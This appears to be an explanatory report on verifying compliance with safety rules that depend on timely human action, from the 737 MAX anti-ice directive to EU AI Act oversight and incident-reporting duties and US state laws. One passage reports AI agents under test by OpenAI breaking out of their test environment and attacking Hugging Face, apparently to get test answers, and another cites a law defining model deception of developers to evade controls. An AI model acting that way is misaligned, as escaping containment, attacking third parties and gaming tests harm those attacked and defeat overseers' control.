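# Verifying compliance with safety directives that depend on timely human action under workload

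## What has to be verified, shown on the 737 MAX anti-ice directive

Some safety measures are equipment, such as a guard over a blade or a valve that closes by itself. Others depend on a person taking the right action in time, such as a pilot who switches off a system before it overheats, a control room worker who closes a valve before a tank overflows, or a reviewer who stops an artificial intelligence system before its output does harm. A *safety directive* is a regulator's binding order to remove or limit a stated hazard, and it can require either kind of measure. An inspector can check a guard by looking at it, but an action is harder to check because it takes a few seconds, often in the middle of other work, and usually leaves nothing to inspect.

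The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner in service since 2017, has flown under a directive of this harder sort since August 2023. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, issued it as Airworthiness Directive 2023-15-05; airworthiness directives are the legal form in which the agency orders corrections to aircraft. The part addressed to pilots is two sentences long. The person who must act under such an order is the *operator*, here a pilot. (The FAA uses that word for the airline. *Firm* is less confusing for an airline, and for a plant owner or a laboratory in the same position.)

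### An inlet that can overheat

Ice that forms on the front of a jet engine's housing can break off and go into the engine. To prevent this, pilots switch on the engine anti-ice system, which feeds hot air from the engine to the inlet, the ring-shaped front section of the housing. They also have to switch it off by hand. Gates (2024) explained in *Boeing wants FAA to exempt MAX 7 from safety rules* that on older 737s, which have metal inlets, leaving the system on wastes energy but does no damage. The MAX has carbon composite inlets, which can overheat if the system is left on.

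Boeing notified the FAA of the problem in June 2023 after tests of the MAX, according to the trade site AirInsight. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023), if the anti-ice system runs for more than five minutes in dry air, at certain combinations of altitude, total air temperature and N1, the inner wall of the inlet can get hotter than its material allows and fail. (Total air temperature is what a probe on the moving aircraft registers, which is warmer than the still air outside. N1 is the speed of the engine's fan.) The inlet may then come off. Debris could break a cabin window and depressurise the cabin, or strike the wing or tail so that the pilots lose control. Even if the debris hits nothing, losing the inlet adds so much drag that on some flights the aircraft could run out of fuel before reaching an airport.

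Nobody had reported such a failure in service, and the conditions for one are uncommon. Two people familiar with the details told The Air Current, a trade publication, that the risk arises under specific engine conditions in level flight between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, when the air is dry and around 10 degrees Celsius, a temperature that is rare at that height.

Boeing had no repair ready, which explains most of what the FAA did next. The agency called its order an interim action and said that Boeing was developing a modification, but wrote only that it "might consider additional rulemaking" once one was available. It also skipped the usual public comment before a rule takes effect, reasoning that the danger was too urgent to wait. John Cox, a pilot and independent safety consultant whom Gates interviewed, thought the only alternative for the aircraft already flying was to ground them. He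 did not think the risk justified that, though he called it "a bit of a tough call". Changing what pilots do costs almost nothing and can start within days, so a regulator with an unsafe fleet and no repair available will tend to choose it, as the FAA did in 2018 when it responded to the Lion Air crash with a revision of the flight manual.

### What the FAA ordered

The directive requires changes to two documents. Each firm had 15 days from 25 August 2023, when the directive took effect, to add a new limitation to its airplane flight manual, the approved book of limits and procedures for the aircraft. The FAA allowed firms to do this by inserting a copy of the printed text. By the same deadline, or sooner if it finished the manual sooner, each firm also had to amend its minimum equipment list, which sets out the faults an aircraft may depart with. Under the amendment, an aircraft may not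 depart with an anti-ice valve locked open, a fault that keeps hot air flowing whatever the pilot does with the switch. The FAA wanted further analysis of whether an open valve alone would destroy an inlet.

The agency also estimated a total cost of 34,170 dollars, allowing one work-hour at 85 dollars for each of the 402 aircraft on the US register and nothing for parts. (The worldwide number of affected aircraft was 1,187, according to ch-aviation.) This covers adding a page to the flight manual. The estimate includes nothing for training or for checking whether crews keep to the new limit, because the directive requires neither.

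The directive requires the airline to change the aircraft's manual, and the manual then binds the pilots. FAA rules forbid anyone to fly a civil aircraft in breach of the limitations in its manual, and they require airlines to pass changes on to their pilots and pilots in command to be familiar with the manual. The airline can finish its part in an afternoon, and an inspector can confirm this by reading the manual. Pilots have to do their part every time an aircraft flies out of icing cloud, and the FAA set out no method of checking whether they do.

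### Where the five minutes come from

The new limitation forbids pilots to operate engine anti-ice in flight "when not in actual or anticipated icing conditions". A caution underneath warns that doing so may severely damage the inlet or make it fail. The text added to the manual contains only these two statements and omits the five-minute figure, which appears several times in the FAA's explanation of the hazard.

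Taken literally, the limitation is stricter than a five-minute rule, since it allows no time at all in dry air unless icing is "anticipated". That exception also makes it looser, because a pilot who has just left one cloud and sees another ahead may reasonably anticipate icing and leave the system on. If the second cloud is ten minutes away, the pilot has arguably complied even though the inlet was at risk of overheating. A crew that has only clear sky ahead and switches the system off after four minutes has protected the inlet but broken the limitation. The limitation is also harder to check than a five-minute rule, because a clock or a recording can show how long the system was on but not what the pilot anticipated.

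Crews nevertheless work to a five-minute limit, and accounts differ on where they got the figure. An Associated Press report of August 2023, carried by The Independent, said the FAA required manuals to set a five-minute limit in dry air, which does not match the printed text. Dennis Tajer, an American Airlines captain and spokesman for its pilots' union, the Allied Pilots Association, attributed the warning to an FAA bulletin, according to the magazine Airways. The Air Current's *Boeing withdraws exemption request for 737 Max 7 inlet de-icing system* describes the crew action as a Boeing mitigation that the FAA approved. *Boeing Completes 737 MAX Inlet Anti-Ice Redesign* (Norris, 2025) also attributes the limits on aircraft in service to Boeing. Neither the bulletin nor any Boeing or airline procedure that sets five minutes has been traced. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that someone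 took the figure from the description of the hazard and passed it to crews as practical advice, but that is a guess.

If the guess is right, the five minutes are *guidance*, which is advice on how to meet a directive or use a system safely and is not binding unless a rule makes it so. That can happen quickly. In February 2026 the FAA ordered new pilot checklists for a different MAX fault that can make the cabin dangerously hot. FlightGlobal's *FAA takes action to address 737 Max cabin overheating concern* quotes Boeing as saying that the order "mandates guidance provided by Boeing in January 2026". For the anti-ice system, the five-minute figure in daily use is still not part of the binding text, at least on paper, so anyone verifying compliance must first decide whether to check against the text or the figure.

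### Remembering to switch it off

Early in 2024 Tajer shared a photograph with The Air Current of a yellow note he had stuck above the navigation display on a recent MAX 8 flight, to remind himself to turn the anti-ice off after five minutes. "Easy to get distracted with other duties and miss turning off," he said. Pilots make their own reminders for many tasks, but in this case the MAX has no alert or indication that the system needs to go off, Gates reported.

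This task relies on what psychologists call prospective memory, which means forming an intention now and carrying it out later. It is separate from knowing the procedure. A pilot who forgets the switch could probably recite the limit correctly if asked, but the intention does not come to mind when it is time to act. People do better when an event prompts them than when they must act after a certain amount of time. Leaving icing cloud is a weak prompt because the pilot has to notice that something has stopped, and nothing marks the fifth minute.

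A radio call or a change of route at this point distracts the pilots from keeping track of the time. Afterward, they turn to whatever is most pressing, and the only sign of the unfinished task is a switch in a position that was correct a few minutes earlier. A note on the panel helps somewhat by keeping the task in view, but it looks the same in the first minute as in the ninth, and people stop noticing what is always there. Habit adds to the difficulty. Tajer told Gates that it is not uncommon for pilots on other aircraft to leave the anti-ice on by accident, and on those aircraft they have had no reason to stop doing so.

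The public evidence on how often MAX crews forget to turn the system off is a short passage in the same article in The Air Current. At least one major US airline was monitoring whether its crews turned the system off within five minutes in dry air, and a senior safety official at an airline, speaking anonymously, said that compliance so far had been mixed because pilots can be busy with other tasks. Outsiders can't question the official or see the data. The article doesn't give the number of flights or the share on which the system stayed on too long, and it doesn't explain how the airline told dry air from moist. "Mixed" might mean that crews miss the limit one time in twenty or one time in two. The official's explanation that pilots are busy is plausible and fits what Tajer said, but nobody else has had the chance to test it. If the official was telling the truth, the passage does establish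 that an airline was checking compliance six months after the directive took effect and had not found full compliance.

### The argument over the MAX 7

The public argument about whether memory is good enough began over the MAX 7, the smallest aircraft in the family, which was not yet in service. Boeing wanted to certify it with the same anti-ice system and the same limit on its use. The system did not meet the certification rules, so in November 2023 Boeing asked for a partial exemption from several of them. The FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company* (2023) records a request for relief until 31 May 2026 to give Boeing time to develop and certify design changes.

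Boeing argued mostly that an overheated inlet was very unlikely to break up, Gates reported. The MAX had flown more than 6.5 million hours since 2017 without a report of parts coming off for that reason. In its own risk assessment, Boeing had found such a breakup "extremely improbable" because it would take several independent failures under particular conditions. Boeing also argued that the MAX 7, under the same limit, would be no less safe than the MAX 8 and MAX 9 already carrying passengers. The FAA was satisfied that switching the system off after five minutes kept the existing fleet safe until Boeing had a fix, according to The Air Current.

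If an event has not happened in 6.5 million flight hours, the usual statistical bound (three divided by the number of hours, at 95% confidence) puts its rate at probably less than about one in two million hours. In certification work, "extremely improbable" conventionally means something like one in a billion hours. The clean record is therefore compatible with Boeing's claim but falls far short of proving it, so the proof has to come from the risk assessment. Most of those hours also date from before August 2023, when pilots had no reason to hurry, so they are some evidence that the dangerous conditions are rare but no evidence that pilots keep the limit.

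Joe Jacobsen and Mike Dostert, two retired FAA safety engineers, disputed that it would take several failures. "A pilot forgetting to turn it off, that's all it takes," Jacobsen told Gates. Dostert added that the heat could damage both engines at the same time. Both men advise the Foundation for Aviation Safety, which a former Boeing manager set up after the two fatal MAX crashes and which had asked the FAA to refuse, so they were not neutral, but their argument can be judged on its merits. The two sides seem to have counted failures differently. If a forgotten switch counts as a failure, that one failure and some unusual weather are enough, but if the analysis assumes that pilots will keep the limit, something else has to break first. How far the analysis should rely on pilots depends on how they behave, and in Gates's account neither Boeing nor its critics offered figures on that.

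Senator Tammy Duckworth, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on aviation safety, took the engineers' side. In her letter to the head of the FAA, Duckworth (2024) called the design "a single point of failure subject to human error" and pointed out that aircraft already in service had the same design. She also argued that an exemption would give Boeing less reason to hurry the repair. Tajer objected that his union did not want "exemptions and accommodations that depend on human memory".

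Cox raised another difficulty, which is that an aircraft near the tops of clouds may pass in and out of moisture repeatedly. "Do you turn it on, turn it off, turn it on, turn it off?" he asked Gates. A pilot who does so and loses track may go back into cloud with the system off, collect ice on the inlet, and send that ice into the engine when switching the system on again. So a crew cannot make itself safe by turning the system off early. Cox still thought the limit was probably the best compromise available for the aircraft in service, but he advised against the exemption because he saw a difference between finding an unsafe condition in a fleet that is already flying and certifying a new aircraft with a known one. That distinction seems right as far as the alternatives go, since they were grounding the MAX 8 and 9 and delaying the MAX 7.

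### The redesign and the aircraft without it

The FAA never ruled on the request. Duckworth met Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, on 24 January 2024, less than three weeks after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Calhoun later said that she had persuaded him to drop the request. Boeing withdrew it on 29 January and promised to "incorporate an engineering solution" during certification, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *Boeing withdraws request for safety waiver for the 737 Max 7*.

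The engineering took much longer than the one year Boeing mentioned in January 2024. By July the company had decided on a design, but tests showed that it created another safety issue, as The Air Current later reported, and the engineers started again. FlightGlobal reported that they were still weighing options in July 2025, and Norris reported a finished design that November. On 3 August 2026 the FAA certified the MAX 7 with a redesigned anti-ice system that helps to "prevent the engine inlet from overheating" (FAA, 2026). The MAX 10 followed on 20 October.

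The older aircraft still do not have the fix, which Boeing had planned to have ready for them by the end of May 2026. In July, Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) still said that the company would introduce the new system in production of all models and retrofit it across the fleet in service. The retrofit is Boeing's plan, and no FAA order making it compulsory is apparent as of late October 2026, though one may exist or be on its way. The approval of the MAX 10 triggered some fleet-wide deadlines. In *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, Ryan (2026) gives October 2029 as the date by which existing MAXs must have certain changes. He describes changes to the sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the airflow and to the warnings that crews receive, but does not mention anti-ice.

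The fleet has roughly doubled in three years, from 1,187 aircraft, 402 of them in the United States. The National's *FAA orders inspections of more than 470 Boeing 737 Max jets* (2026) gives a total of about 2,300 in August 2026, including 823 in the United States. Presumably nearly all of them have the original system. The interim measure, which cost 85 dollars per aircraft, has been in force for more than three years. Norris wrote that the limits will stay until the new inlet is available for retrofit.

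### Four things to check

A regulator that asks whether the directive is working could mean any of four things, and in the anti-ice case the answer is different for each.

It may want to know about *adoption*, meaning whether firms have put the instruction into their manuals, training and procedures. The directive requires part of this, namely the pages in the manual and the equipment list, which an inspector can check at a desk. Whether firms have done the rest is less certain, because the FAA prescribed no training. Adoption by the firm also doesn't determine what pilots do in the cockpit. Tajer's note was his own arrangement, and a colleague with the same manual on the next flight might have had nothing similar.

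*Feasibility* means that trained operators can complete the action in the time they have, under realistic conditions. The *time available* runs from the first cue to the moment when acting no longer prevents the harm. The *time required* is how long an operator takes to notice the cue, decide and finish the action. The *time margin* is the time available minus the time required. As an invented example, suppose the inlet stays safe for 300 seconds after the aircraft leaves cloud. The pilot takes 20 seconds to notice the dry air, 10 to judge that no more cloud is coming and 5 to move the switches. The time required is 35 seconds, which leaves a margin of 265. If a change of route keeps both pilots busy and neither notices the dry air for six minutes, the time required rises to 375 seconds and the margin falls to minus 75, even though moving the switches still takes only 5 seconds.

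The two cases differed in *workload*, the demands on an operator at a given moment relative to what that person can handle, so a demonstration by a rested pilot with nothing else to do proves little about feasibility. The flight tests and analysis that the FAA cites in the directive concern inlet temperature. The FAA cites no trial of whether crews with other things to do remember the switch. Cox's aircraft at the cloud tops would be a good scenario for such a trial.

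*Performance* means that operators completed the action in time when the situation called for it. Here the evidence is the anonymous official's description, "mixed". Performance is harder to observe than most of what aviation regulators order. When the FAA told airlines in August 2026 to inspect 471 MAXs for cracks near the forward galley door, as The National reported, a second inspector could check the same metal. An inspector can check whether a switch was on during a past flight only through recorded flight data. The absence of damaged inlets is poor evidence of performance, because in most weather a crew can forget the action without damaging the inlets.

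The remaining thing to verify is *effectiveness*, which means that the action, once performed, reduced the hazard. Boeing's tests support it in the ordinary case, where the pilot turns the switch, the valve closes and the inlet cools. But pilots at American Airlines worried that the work-around might not deal adequately with failures in flight, according to Aviation Week's *Pilots Examining In-Flight 737 MAX Anti-Ice Risks*. One example would be a valve that stuck open after take-off, since the amended equipment list catches that fault only at the gate. In two cabin-overheating events in 2026, FlightGlobal reported, crews could not control the temperature with the procedures they had, so the worry has a basis.

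Simple arithmetic shows how the four fit together. Let *h* be the rate at which the hazard would do harm if pilots did nothing, *p* the share of occasions on which they act in time, and *e* the share of those on which the action works. The remaining rate of harm is then *h*(1 − *pe*). Adoption and feasibility raise *p*, but neither of them is *p*. If the action always works, the directive cuts the risk by a factor of 20 when crews act in time on 95% of occasions and by a factor of 2.5 when they do so on 60%, though a safety official could call either result mixed.

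Even this assumes that crews are no more likely to forget in the dangerous conditions than in others, which may be too optimistic. Airliners often fly level between 20,000 and 30,000 feet because a controller has interrupted their climb or descent, when crews are busy.

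## AI safety rules that depend on a person acting in time

The FAA wrote its anti-ice directive after engineers had found a specific fault, and pilots can prevent the damage it causes with a specific switch. Legislators who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) rarely know that much in advance. They mostly require that someone be able to step in, without specifying what could go wrong or how long that person will have to act. When they set a deadline in hours or days, it is nearly always for reporting harm that has already happened.

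The broadest of these rules are in the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. It divides most duties between two kinds of firm. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it. The *deployer* uses it. A software company that sells a program for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that ranks applicants with it is a deployer. Between them they have to arrange *human oversight*, the assignment of people to watch an AI system in use and to correct, override or stop it. A recruiter who does this for the employer is an operator in the same sense as a pilot with a switch to turn off. (The Act uses "operator" for the firms instead.)

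### When the European duties start

The oversight duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, remote biometric identification or running critical infrastructure. Others are products, or safety components of products, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, including those on lifts, machinery and medical devices.

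The duties for Annex III systems were to start on 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I systems on 2 August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attribute it mainly to delays in preparing the technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that would assess and supervise the systems.

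One of the late standards covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In December 2025, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor listed it as still under development (AESIA, 2025). Until a standard exists, every provider and inspector has to work out independently what effective oversight consists of.

As of autumn 2026, the Act does not yet require deployers to assign an overseer to a high-risk system. The existing training duty has also become weaker. Firms used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but since July they have only had to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

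Many systems will also stay outside the rules after the new dates. The Act applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could run for years without meeting the oversight requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

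### What the provider has to build

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text that includes the July amendments. The provider may build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

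When the system reaches the deployer, it must let overseers understand its limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They must be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Article 14 sets no time limit for the overseer to act, though the word "effective" seems to imply one. If a faulty system does its damage in 10 seconds and an alert overseer needs 40 to notice, decide and press stop, the time margin is minus 30 seconds, and it would be odd to call the oversight effective. But somebody would still have to establish both times for every system and every kind of fault, and Article 14 doesn't prescribe how. The provider's duty is also to enable oversight, so a provider that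 supplies a working stop button, clear displays and sound instructions has arguably done its part even if nobody ever presses the button.

AESIA's guide shows how much this leaves open. It distinguishes three roles for a person: intervening in every decision, monitoring the system's operation, and deciding when to use the system at all. It adds that intervening in every decision is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. In one of its hypothetical examples, a smart insulin pump's sensor fails, the system proposes the wrong dose, and the patient injects it without a doctor's review. The example shows why oversight is necessary. A review the next morning would not have helped, but the example doesn't specify how soon a review has to happen.

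The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can be especially harmful to the person identified.

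If a busy overseer fails to press stop, the AI system carries on, but when a rule requires people to confirm a match, nothing happens to the person in the picture until they do. Workload can still undermine the two-person rule, because reviewers with a long queue can clear it fastest by agreeing with the machine, or the second reviewer can simply agree with the first. Two confirmations on file therefore don't establish that anyone looked carefully at the faces.

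### What the deployer's staff have to do

The people who watch the system usually work for the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff for this purpose. The Article does not limit how many cases one person may oversee or what other work that person may have.

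The Article also requires the deployer to monitor the system for problems. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority "without undue delay". If it identifies a serious incident, it must "immediately" inform the provider first and then the others, including the authority. A bank or insurer subject to EU rules on internal governance can satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

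Article 26 sets a deadline in hours for police who use AI to search recorded material for a suspect. They must ask a judge or another independent authority for permission in advance or, at the latest, within 48 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. An inspector can check whether the request was on time by comparing two timestamps. Checking whether a deployer suspended a system without undue delay is harder, because the inspector has to decide when the deployer first had reason to worry, which may mean reading several people's e-mails.

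Some deployers don't seem to know that the task is theirs. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, before the postponement, an adviser to SMEs described "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception about Article 26. This is one person's experience, without numbers, but the mistake is easy to make. The product comes with a stop button and a chapter on oversight, so a buyer may well think the provider has dealt with oversight.

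Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Mannheim, made a related complaint to Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. He said too many people regard oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once a human is looking. He also doubted that training is a reliable remedy. Judges, he said, have extensive training in judging, but there is little research on what would improve their handling of AI advice. If he is right, a training certificate is fairly weak evidence that an overseer has the "competence" Article 26 requires.

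### Why a check on the provider is not enough

An inspector who visits the provider of the recruitment program can confirm that the stop control exists, press it and time how long the system takes to halt. These checks are evidence of whether a person who has already decided to stop the system can do so in time. But the inspector can't find out there whether a recruiter with 200 applications to review before lunch ever disagrees with the ranking. The provider's design can make timely action more or less likely, but how often people act in time depends on the deployer and may differ between two employers who bought the same program.

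The July amendments also divide responsibility for checking compliance. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, supervise most high-risk systems. For AI used in policing, border management and justice, member states must assign supervision to data protection authorities or to bodies designated under the same conditions. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, now has sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they are built on. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, as the large language models behind chatbots do. The AI Office's powers range from requesting information to carrying out on-site inspections.

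That exclusive authority covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same group of companies as the provider. If a large AI developer built a recruitment system on its own model and sold it to a supermarket chain, the AI Office would check the design, and a national authority would check whether the chain's recruiters oversee the system. The Act requires the two to cooperate, and each has information that the other needs. For example, a recruiter may never override the system's ranking out of carelessness, or because the screen makes errors almost impossible to see.

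### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Article 73 of the Act sets deadlines, in days, for providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

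artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an unofficial copy of the text, gives the limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or probably did, and in any case within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died. It is two days for disrupted infrastructure and for what the Act calls a widespread infringement. A provider that lacks the full facts may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

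These periods run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This could mean that the deployer's awareness always counts, or that it counts only when the deployer has to report in the provider's place, which it must do if it can't reach the provider. If a grid company notices at noon on Monday that an AI system has wrecked a substation, and its message reaches the provider at noon on Tuesday, the provider has until Wednesday on the first reading and until Thursday on the second. On the first reading, half the provider's time has passed before it hears from the grid company.

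The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on the Article by 2 August 2025. It released a draft for comment that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and no final version appears to have been published as of late October 2026.

Sources disagree on when Article 73 starts to apply. The unofficial copy gives 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives the same date for the products in Section A of Annex I. Latvijas Banka, the central bank of Latvia, gives the postponed dates of December 2027 and August 2028. The later dates seem the better reading, because Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the first three sections of Chapter III, which the EU postponed. The exemption for systems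 already on the market also supports the later dates. The earlier date has some support on a literal reading, because the EU postponed only those three sections and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. A provider whose system killed somebody next month would be unwise to rely on the later dates as a reason not to report it.

Reports under Article 73 will provide little evidence of how well overseers perform. If an overseer stops a faulty system in time, there is no incident to report, and if an overseer misses a harmless error, that isn't reported either. The authorities will learn about some of the failures that caused damage, but not how many times the same people had the same chance to act.

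### Deadlines for the most capable models

Separate rules apply to the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The corresponding term in EU law is models "with systemic risk", roughly those that could do harm on a large scale. Article 55, the binding text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires their providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The law firm also notes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

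The reporting deadlines are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply. A signatory sends a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. As with the five minutes in the MAX cockpit, these figures appear in guidance and not in the binding text.

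The Code also requires each signatory to decide who inside the firm is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles must have the staff, money, information and computing power they need. Knowing who should act doesn't establish whether that person will be available to respond when an alarm goes off.

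Two American states have passed laws that set deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Most of the incidents that the law defines involve actual injury or catastrophic harm, but one requires only that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred.

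All these deadlines run from when the firm learns of the incident, so the law does not limit how long the firm takes to notice it. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently in search of test answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A reporting period that began with that discovery would have started a week after the attack ended.

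Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. The duty to report had applied to new frontier models since August 2025, but according to Help Net Security, the AI Office and the national authorities only began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack.

### Crisis conversations and driverless cars

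A few rules require a person to do a specific task while the harm can still be prevented. In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and conversation, such as companion chatbots. The draft required a human to take over the conversation if a user explicitly announced a plan for suicide or self-harm, and required the provider to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact promptly. It set no deadline in minutes. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether they still require a human to take over, so anyone verifying compliance would need to check the Chinese text first.

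If the requirement survived, the provider couldn't leave the task to a deployer, because the provider runs the conversation itself. Staffing would be the hard part, since a provider with ten trained people on duty can take over only ten conversations at once. An eleventh user would have to wait, so a demonstration with one simulated user would prove very little.

California's rules for driverless cars come closer to stating a response time. Under Assembly Bill 1777, in force since July 2026, a manufacturer of driverless cars must keep an emergency telephone line for police and firefighters, staffed by a person who knows where the car is and what it is doing. Officials may also send an electronic order to keep cars away from a place such as a burning building, and within two minutes of receiving it the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. In 2025 the state's Department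 of Motor Vehicles proposed requiring manufacturers to answer officials' calls within 30 seconds, though the adopted wording may differ. The statute apparently does not require a person to handle the two-minute order, so a manufacturer could automate its response.

### The duties side by side

For each rule, the table lists who must act, on what cue and how fast. "National authority" means the market surveillance authority or the body that takes its place.

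| Rule | Who must act | Cue | Time allowed | Record left | Who may check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Art. 14: override or stop | Overseer, usually at the deployer | Anomaly or doubtful output | No figure; oversight must be "effective" | System log, if it captures the intervention | National authority; AI Office for some providers |
| AI Act, Art. 14: biometric match | Two trained people at the deployer | A match | No figure; no action until both confirm | The two confirmations | National authority |
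| AI Act, Art. 26: suspend use | Deployer | Reason to think that normal use presents a risk | No figure; notice "without undue delay" | Notice to provider and authority | National authority |
| AI Act, Art. 26: pass on an incident | Deployer | Serious incident identified | "Immediately" | Notice to provider and authority | National authority |
| AI Act, Art. 26: police search of recordings | Police force | Use of the system | 48 hours to request permission | Police file, annual report | National and data protection authorities |
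| AI Act, Art. 73 | Provider | Awareness of a serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Incident report | National authority or AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Frontier provider that signed | Awareness of a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | First report, updates, final report | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Report to the state or other authority | Office of Emergency Services, Attorney General |
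| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Report to the state | State AI office, Attorney General |
| China, draft rules of 2025 | Provider's staff | User announces suicide or self-harm | No figure | Conversation log, if kept | Cyberspace Administration |
| California AB 1777 | Manufacturer's remote staff or its software | Order to clear an area | 2 minutes | Times of order and fleet command, if kept | Department of Motor Vehicles |

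Only the last row lists a time short enough to compare with how long a person at a control desk needs to act. California's 24-hour notice may help while a danger continues, but the other reporting deadlines mainly help authorities prevent the next incident.

For the stop function in Article 14, the provider is probably best placed to supply the missing number, because it knows how quickly its system can do damage. It could put a maximum response time, or a maximum number of cases per overseer, in the instructions for use. Article 26 obliges deployers to follow those instructions, much as FAA rules oblige pilots to follow the flight manual, so the figure would have some legal force. A deployer might argue that the same Article leaves it free to organise its own staff. Providers have a commercial reason to leave the number out, because a system that needs one attentive person for every 20 cases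 is harder to sell than one whose instructions recommend "appropriate" oversight.

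## Records, attestations and audits

A regulator checking whether a firm has obeyed a safety directive usually starts with documents, because the firm can produce its manual, its training register and a letter from a manager within a day, and an official can read them in an afternoon without leaving the office.

A *record* is a document made as part of the work, such as a training sheet that a pilot signs or a checklist that a nurse ticks during an operation. An *attestation* is a firm's signed statement that it has complied. In an *audit*, someone who did not produce the documents checks them, and what staff say about them, against a written list of requirements. The auditor may be an employee of the firm, an outside contractor or an official.

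### What an auditor does

Suppose an auditor visits an airline with 40 MAX aircraft and 800 pilots to check compliance with the anti-ice directive. She first lists what the directive requires, which is the new limitation in every flight manual and the amended equipment list, each dated within the deadline. To add training to the list, she needs another rule to support it, because the directive doesn't require any.

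She then checks all forty manuals against the printed text, since there are few enough to do so. If the airline also sent its 800 pilots a notice to read and sign, she will probably check a random sample of pilots for signatures instead of checking them all. Suppose she samples 60 and finds that all of them signed. If 5% of the pilots had not signed, the chance of a sample of 60 including none of them would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so she can be roughly 95% confident that fewer than 40 signatures are missing. She also asks a few pilots what the limit is and traces one notice from the manager who wrote it to the pilot who signed it. Finally, she writes up any problems, the airline corrects them, and she returns to confirm the corrections.

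This is good evidence of adoption, but the 95% refers to signatures and doesn't show whether pilots operate the anti-ice switch as directed. Leaving the anti-ice on for nine minutes creates no document, so the auditor has nothing in the files to sample.

Financial auditors distinguish the design of a control from its operation. To test its operation, they sample transactions from across the year and look for evidence that somebody carried out the control each time. An auditor could partly verify a safety action in the same way if the firm recorded every occasion that called for it. The reliability of the test would depend on how soon after each occasion the firm made the record.

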